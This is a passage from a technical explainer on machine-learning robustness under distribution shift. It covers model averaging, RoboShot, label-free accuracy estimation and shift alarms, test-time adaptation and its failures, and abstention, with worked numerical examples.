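This result concerns the number of examples needed, not the number of domains. The number of examples grows with the number of sources, $k$, because the learner has to rule out classifiers that fail on even one source. If classifiers may fail on a share $\gamma$ of the sources, $1/\gamma$ replaces $k$ in the formula. With 1,000 hospitals and a $\gamma$ of 1%, the factor falls from 1,000 to 100. Allowing these failures weakens the guarantee, because the classifiers that are no longer ruled out may do worse on the target. These lower bounds hold even if one classifier in the class makes no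 errors on the target. Labelled target examples don't reduce the worst-case requirement until there are enough of them to learn from the target alone.

### Averaging different models

Averaging models can help even when each of them relies on shortcuts. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, illustrate this with a brown dog on grass. In the training data, dogs are black and stand on a floor, cows stand on grass, and camels are brown. One model uses shape and background, and another uses shape and fur. Their scores for the three animals are:

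| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models are wrong, but their average is right, because the shortcuts point to different wrong answers while shape supports the same right one.

Lin and colleagues found many such cases with WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of CLIP before and after fine-tuning. Average accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet was 58.1% for the original model, 53.8% for the fine-tuned model and 63.0% for the model with averaged weights. WiSE-FT used no target data for training.

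The benefit of averaging models' outputs depends on the models having different weaknesses. In one experiment, each handwritten digit came with 32 coloured patches that all predicted the label in training but were much less reliable in the test. Two networks scored 48.6% and 49.3% in one of the test conditions, and averaging their outputs gave 55.3%. With a single coloured feature, averaging helped little because both networks had learned the same shortcut.

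Averaging can reduce accuracy if one model is much weaker than the other. An overconfident model can also dominate the average. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned CLIP was right 37% of the time, but its average confidence was above 70%. Lin and colleagues reduced this overconfidence by fine-tuning with softened labels and blended pairs of images. Averaging the resulting model with the original CLIP raised accuracy on the shifted sets from 63.0% to 64.9%.

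### Removing unhelpful directions with a language model

RoboShot changes neither the weights nor the training data. Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, designed it for models such as CLIP. It works in four steps:

1. A language model receives a description of the task and lists misleading differences between the classes, such as water and land backgrounds for waterbirds and landbirds. It also lists real differences, such as the length of the beak.
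2. The text encoder turns each pair of phrases into embeddings. Subtracting one from the other gives a direction $v$ for a misleading difference or $u$ for a real one.
3. RoboShot removes the part of the image embedding $x$ that lies along $v$ and doubles the part along $u$:

$$x\leftarrow x-\frac{\langle x,v\rangle}{\langle v,v\rangle}\,v,\qquad x\leftarrow x+\frac{\langle x,u\rangle}{\langle u,u\rangle}\,u.$$

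4. The model compares the new embedding with the class names as usual.

Suppose the embedding of an image of a landbird over water has a component of 0.7 for water and 0.3 for landbird. The class embeddings also mix birds with backgrounds, so the image scores 0.10 for "waterbird" and −0.10 for "landbird" and is misclassified. The direction obtained from the language model is slightly inaccurate, with 0.9 for water and 0.1 for landbird. Removing this direction from the image embedding leaves −0.02 for water and 0.22 for landbird. The scores become −0.14 for "waterbird" and 0.14 for "landbird", so the image is classified correctly even before the second change.

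The table shows results on Waterbirds, a test set in which some birds appear against the wrong background. The worst group is the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy.

| Model | Average before | Average after | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 80.7% | 82.0% | 27.9% | 54.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 88.7% | 79.9% | 27.3% | 45.2% |
| AltCLIP | 90.1% | 78.5% | 35.8% | 54.8% |
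| ALIGN | 72.0% | 50.9% | 50.3% | 41.0% |

Worst-group accuracy improved for three of the four models, but average accuracy fell by 9 to 21 points for three of them. ALIGN's accuracy fell both on average and on its worst group, although the gap between the two narrowed from 21.7 to 9.9 points. Results were better on some other tasks. On chest X-rays, a medical version of CLIP improved from 28.9% to 41.6% on its worst group, and its average accuracy rose by about one point.

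RoboShot also depends on the quality of the language model's suggestions. On PACS, ChatGPT's suggestions raised CLIP ViT-B/32's worst-group accuracy from 82.1% to 86.3%, but suggestions from two weaker models, GPT-2 and LLaMA, lowered it to 74.0% and 71.9%. If a language model wrongly labels a useful feature as misleading, RoboShot removes information that the classifier needs. ChatGPT's training data may also have included descriptions of well-known test sets such as Waterbirds, in which case its suggestions could be less reliable for a new task.

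## Detecting and reducing failure without labels

Once a model is in use, its operators can see the target inputs they lacked during training, but usually not the correct answers. Without those answers, accuracy is hard and often impossible to calculate before the predictions reach users (Mougan Navarro, 2025, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*). Operators can still ask whether the inputs have changed, whether accuracy has fallen, and whether the inputs alone are enough to improve the model.

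Accuracy doesn't always fall when the inputs change, as the off-peak traffic forecasts showed. In one test in *When to Trust a PFN*, using census income data, a tabular model was 9.4 points more accurate on the shifted data than on the source data, but an alarm based on the model's confidence still went off every time. Accuracy can also fall while the inputs stay the same, if the correct answers change.

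### Average confidence and a confidence threshold

A classifier assigns a probability to every class, and the highest of these is its confidence. If it is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy. The simplest estimate of target accuracy is therefore the average confidence on target inputs. But networks calibrated on source data are seldom calibrated on new data, as Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, point out. Their own method needs only a threshold:

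1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on labelled source examples that it wasn't trained on.
2. Find the threshold $t$ for which the share of these examples with confidence above $t$ equals that accuracy.
3. Estimate target accuracy as the share of unlabelled target inputs with confidence above $t$.

Suppose a classifier gets four out of five source examples right, and its confidences on the five are 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. A threshold of 0.70 matches this accuracy, because four of the five confidences are above it. If the confidences on five target inputs are 0.97, 0.90, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55, three are above the threshold, so the estimated target accuracy is 60%. Averaging the target confidences would give an estimate of 76%.

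The table shows the average error of the two estimates, in percentage points, after the researchers calibrated each network on source data. The threshold column is for a version that uses the prediction's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, instead of the highest probability.

| Shift | Average confidence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial damage | 11.9 | 3.9 |
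| WILDS satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Living things, new kinds within each class | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Other objects, new kinds within each class | 29.9 | 18.3 |

The threshold was much more accurate throughout, but its errors were still large when the target contained new kinds of object.

### Agreement between models

Two classifiers can be compared on unlabelled inputs by counting how often they give the same answer. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that when source and target accuracy lie on a line, the agreement between pairs of neural networks does too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. This makes it possible to find the accuracy line without target labels:

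1. Take several networks trained for the same task.
2. For each pair, measure how often the two agree on source inputs and on target inputs.
3. Apply the probit transformation to these rates and fit a line with slope $a$ and intercept $b$.
4. If the points lie close to the line, use it to convert each network's source accuracy into an estimate of its target accuracy.

For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A network with 95% source accuracy has a probit of 1.645. The line maps this to 1.192, which corresponds to an estimated target accuracy of 88.3%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%.

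A refined version also uses how often each network agrees with the others on the target. The table compares its average error, in percentage points, with those of the other two methods.

| Target | Agreement | Threshold | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, a repeated collection | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| WILDS satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
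| Camelyon17 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.3 |
| WILDS wildlife | 5.0 | 12.1 | 4.5 |

The threshold method did slightly better on ImageNet-V2, with an error of 1.1 points compared with 2.1 for agreement. The main advantage of agreement is that users can judge whether to trust the estimate by how well the agreement line fits. On Camelyon17, the line had an $R^2$ of only 0.23, so a user would have had reason not to trust the estimate. The agreement method needs several networks, but using saved checkpoints from a single training run gave errors of only 2 to 4 points in two tests. The method doesn't work for other kinds of model, such as random forests, whose agreement and accuracy follow different lines.

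### High confidence with low accuracy

All three methods can miss a severe failure. For example, the classifier that follows colour might report confidences that exactly match its accuracy on source inputs, which is 96% when shape agrees with colour and 75% when it doesn't. In the target data, the meaning of colour reverses, and the two cues disagree on 70% of inputs instead of 30%.

| | Source | Target |
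|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 90% | 81% |
| Threshold estimate | 90% | 77% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 10% |

In the source data, the 10% of inputs that the model gets wrong equal a third of the share on which the cues disagree. The threshold method, with ties broken at random, therefore also counts a third of such inputs in the target data as errors. Measuring agreement between networks does not detect the failure either, because two networks that follow colour give the same answer to every input in both the source and target data.

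Garg and colleagues prove that their method gives the right estimate in a similar task, where a shortcut also becomes less reliable. In their task, the stable feature always determines the label, so $P(y\mid x)$ doesn't change. But in this example, shape sometimes indicates the wrong label, so the label probabilities for a given combination of shape and colour are different at the target.

Every method must assume something about $P(y\mid x)$, because unlabelled inputs look the same whether or not the correct answers change. Garg and colleagues prove that an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy is identifiable only if the available data and the assumptions together determine $P(y\mid x)$ on the target distribution. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that accuracy estimators commonly assume $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same.

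Two standard assumptions can lead to different accuracy estimates from the same data. In the earlier diagnostic test example, the share of positive results fell from 18% to 10.8%. If the disease has become rarer but ill and healthy people each test positive at the same rate as before (label shift), the test is still 90% accurate. If people with a given result are as likely to be ill as before (covariate shift), it is 93.5% accurate. Collecting more unlabelled results can't show which assumption is true. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point about prediction sets, which are lists of plausible answers. It says that even perfect knowledge of the target inputs does not reveal which labels belong to which inputs.

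Performance estimates that rely on an assumption about the new data can still be useful. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that average confidence was more sensitive to shift than an estimate that compares the detector's outputs with the label frequencies in training. Most of that estimate's errors were below 0.1, but it would presumably become less reliable if the true label frequencies moved far from those in training.

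A small random sample of labelled target inputs can be used to estimate accuracy without such assumptions. With 100 labels and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the estimate is 4 percentage points, whatever kind of shift has occurred.

### Alarms for harmful shift

An operator may only need to know whether accuracy has dropped by a worrying amount. *When to Trust a PFN* (November 2026) introduces an alarm for tabular foundation models that works by forcing a copy of the model to contradict itself:

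1. Set aside a small labelled sample of source rows, the anchor.
2. Record the model's predictions on a batch of unlabelled rows.
3. Train only the last part of the model for 50 steps to answer correctly on the anchor and to disagree with its recorded predictions on the batch.
4. Record the final loss on the anchor, then restore the original model.
5. Repeat this with 50 batches known to come from the source, and raise the alarm if the new batch's loss is lower than about 95% of theirs.

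If the batch resembles the source, changing the model's predictions on the batch also damages its predictions on the anchor, so the anchor loss stays high. If the batch is very different, the model can change its predictions there while preserving those on the anchor, and the loss falls. When the distribution has not shifted, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% plus 1/51, or about 7%.

The researchers compared the alarm with 15 other signals on 14 datasets. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, as it did on seven datasets. The table shows some of the signals, with results averaged separately over the seven datasets with harmful shifts and the other seven.

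| Signal | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silence on other shifts |
|---|---|---|
| New method with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| New method with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Highest class probability | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth, based on gradients | 76% | 64% |
| D-MMD, a distance between distributions | 94% | 17% |

The distance detected harmful shifts well mainly because it flagged almost everything. With the model TabICL, the new method caught as many harmful shifts as plain confidence and raised fewer needless alarms. With TabPFN, it had no clear advantage over GradOrth. The researchers also chose the method's learning rate for each test using data they knew to be shifted, which an operator wouldn't have. They report that a fixed rate gives similar detection on average.

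It is debatable whether some of the alarms were needless. On data from a bank's marketing campaigns, the new method almost always raised the alarm, and accuracy had fallen by 4.4 points, just under the cut-off. But some needless alarms are unavoidable, because accuracy changes only if inputs become more or less common in the regions where the model makes mistakes, and changes elsewhere also trigger the alarm. The method isn't designed for pure label shift or for changes in $P(y\mid x)$.

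### Choosing a model without target labels

A hospital choosing among several models needs to know only which will do best on its own patients. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante, 2026) tested a way to rank them. The test used six pretrained models for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, with labelled images from one of three source datasets and unlabelled images from the Spanish dataset PadChest.

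For each model, they sorted the target images by predicted probability of pneumonia and divided them into groups. They labelled every image in a group "healthy", added the same number of source images with pneumonia, and trained a small classifier to tell the two sets apart. They then trained a second classifier with the group labelled "pneumonia" and the same number of healthy source images. If the group is mostly healthy, the first classifier does well on held-out source images and the second does badly. If the group is a mixture, both classifiers do about equally well. The difference between the two classifiers' performance is the pseudo-label discrepancy, and a model that separates the patients well produces groups with large discrepancies.

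The researchers used source labels to fit a small classifier to each model's features. The table shows the resulting rank correlation with the models' true order.

| Source | Held-out source images | Ranking by discrepancy | Ranking by source AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 7,506 | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| NIH | 954 | 0.943 | 0.829 |
| CheXpert | 113 | 0.943 | 0.943 |

With six models, 0.943 means one neighbouring pair is in the wrong order, so these differences are small. When the models classified images from text descriptions alone, source AUROC gave the better ranking for two of the three sources.

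The discrepancy was more useful when few held-out labels were available. With 50 held-out images from CheXpert, its average correlation was 0.880, compared with 0.706 for source AUROC. However, the researchers reduced only the number of held-out images and kept all the labelled training images, so a hospital with few labels overall might not see the same benefit. They also used target labels to give the target set the same share of pneumonia as the source, although they say the method doesn't depend on this.

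### Two ways to adapt a model

Test-time adaptation tries to improve a model using only the inputs it receives. The simplest form applies to networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each internal value $h$:

$$\hat h=\gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta.$$

The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ normally come from the training data, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned parameters. If noise or fog shifts all the internal values, the old $\mu$ and $\sigma$ no longer match them. The first mechanism recalculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the current batch of target inputs and leaves $\gamma$ and $\beta$ unchanged.

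The second mechanism also changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$, by gradient descent, to reduce the average entropy of the predictions:

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c.$$

A 70/30 prediction has an entropy of 0.61 and a 90/10 prediction has an entropy of 0.33, so lowering entropy makes the model more confident. This helps if its top answers are mostly right, but entropy doesn't depend on whether they are. TENT, a widely used method, combines both mechanisms.

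Neither mechanism is strictly zero-shot, because the model's prediction for an image depends on the other images in the batch and, with TENT, on all earlier batches.

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, compared both approaches with a frozen network on CIFAR-10 images artificially damaged in 15 ways at five levels of severity.

| Severity | Frozen | New statistics only | TENT |
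|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

Over all 75 conditions, new statistics raised accuracy by 12.2 points and TENT raised it by 13.3, so most of the benefit came from the new statistics, the simpler mechanism. Adaptation lowered accuracy in six or seven conditions, mostly slight changes in brightness, fog or contrast that the frozen network already handled well. These losses were small, such as 1.1 points for TENT on the mildest brightness change. But each batch contained 200 images with the same kind of damage, which favours adaptation.

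### How adaptation fails

A small batch gives noisy estimates of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024) tested batches of 1 to 2,048 inputs and found that methods based on normalisation statistics collapse when batches are too small. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw only a mild effect, but their smallest batch had 32 images.

Unbalanced classes cause a different problem. Suppose an internal value is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, so its mean is 0 when the two are equally common. In a batch of only cats, the mean is +1, and subtracting it leaves 0 for every image, so normalisation removes the information that identified them as cats. *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reports that this imbalance sometimes causes catastrophic failure. Its method recalculates the statistics for only some of the internal values,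 because those in later layers are more sensitive to label shift.

Real data often arrive in batches that contain only a few of the possible classes. Consecutive video frames show the same activity, and satellite images of one area may lack most types of land. Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, found that existing adaptation methods often lowered CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on such data. Their own method represents each class by a weighted average of its text embedding and the images provisionally assigned to it. Together, $n$ assigned images get a weight of $n/(n+1)$, so a class with no images in the batch keeps its original text embedding.

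Minimising entropy can also reinforce early errors. A model that gives the same answer to everything with complete certainty has zero entropy, the lowest possible value. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) describes models collapsing in this way. Guha Majumdar and Saha found no collapse over 256 batches, but they didn't test unbalanced classes. Some methods use a second model, the teacher, to supply provisional answers for the model that adapts. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes keeping the teacher fixed so that errors in the adapting model can't degrade it.

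### Comparisons with leaving the model frozen

Adaptation also takes time, which most tests don't measure. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) measured how this affects accuracy on ImageNet pictures with severe artificial damage. The table shows accuracy in three situations. In the second, batches arrive as fast as the frozen model can process them, and a missed batch counts as wrong. In the third, adaptation may add only one second of computing to a run of about 31 seconds, and the model is frozen once that second is used up.

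| Method | No time limit | Fast stream | One second of adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| New statistics only | 31.7% | 30.8% | 31.7% |
| TENT | 42.9% | 16.6% | 0.8% |
| SHOT-IM | 42.4% | 13.5% | 32.2% |
| CMF | 49.1% | 11.5% | 0.5% |

Without a time limit, CMF was the most accurate method, but on the fast stream it processed only a quarter of the batches and did worse than no adaptation. Recalculating the statistics takes almost no extra time, so it kept nearly all of its benefit there.

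When adaptation was frozen early, the accuracy of TENT and CMF fell to 0.1%, chance level for 1,000 classes. Sreeram and colleagues attribute this to the running averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which had not settled after so few batches. SHOT-IM kept the averages from the source data and did not collapse. An operator who stops a faulty adaptation partway can therefore be left with a model far worse than the original, unless they have kept a copy of the original.

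Gains are smaller for vision-language models, which are already more robust. *The Illusion of Progress* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 methods on CLIP. On SigLIP, a similar model trained with a different loss, it tested only the eight methods that adapt to one image at a time. The table shows average accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet and on ten specialised datasets.

| Method | CLIP, shifted | CLIP, specialised | SigLIP, shifted | SigLIP, specialised |
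|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 40.7% | 55.8% | 67.3% | 73.9% |
| TPT | 43.8% | 57.8% | 68.2% | 74.1% |
| ZERO | 44.2% | 55.8% | 72.4% | 71.4% |
| RLCF | 44.2% | 57.1% | 62.9% | 68.9% |

TPT, an early method, makes 63 altered copies of an image and adjusts the text prompt to lower the entropy of the most confident predictions. ZERO only takes a vote among the confident predictions and does slightly better on the shifted sets, so adjusting the prompt may add little beyond the benefit of the copies. RLCF uses CLIP to score the answers, which may be why it harmed SigLIP, the more accurate model. Sheng and colleagues also found that gains in accuracy often came with losses elsewhere, such as in calibration.

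### Abstaining or using a simpler model

If adaptation is too risky, a model can abstain on some inputs and pass them to a person. In the earlier example of easy and hard inputs, the classifier was wrong on 2% of easy inputs and 30% of hard ones. Suppose it abstains on all the hard ones. At the source, this lowers the error on the remaining inputs from 3.4% to 2% and sends 5% of cases to a person. At the target, the error falls from 16% to 2%, but half of all cases go to a person. A hospital that planned its staffing from source data would have ten times as many cases to review as it expected.

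If the reviewer is always right, abstaining on an input is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs a tenth as much as an error, the classifier should abstain on the hard inputs but not the easy ones. This reduces the total cost per 100 target inputs from that of 16 errors to that of 6.

Abstaining on uncertain inputs gives little protection when the model is confidently wrong. The colour classifier is least confident when shape and colour disagree. If it abstains on those inputs in the target data, it leaves 70% of cases unanswered and gets 75% of the rest wrong.

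A system can also switch to a simpler model when an alarm goes off. A classifier that uses only shape is 75% accurate on both the source and target data. Replacing the colour classifier with it raises accuracy by 65 percentage points if the relationship between colour and label has reversed, and lowers it by 15 if the alarm is false. Switching therefore improves accuracy on average if more than about 19% of alarms are genuine. Keeping a second model ready also takes computing power, and Sreeram and colleagues criticise earlier tests for assuming that it can run alongside the first without using extra resources.

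The simpler model also has to be better on the target, which is hard to know without labels. For example, choosing the historical average for weekend traffic required labelled weekend data. A model designed for changing data may not help either. *When to Trust a PFN* also tested a version of TabPFN pretrained on simulated drift, and its accuracy on the 14 shifted datasets was on average 1.4 points lower.
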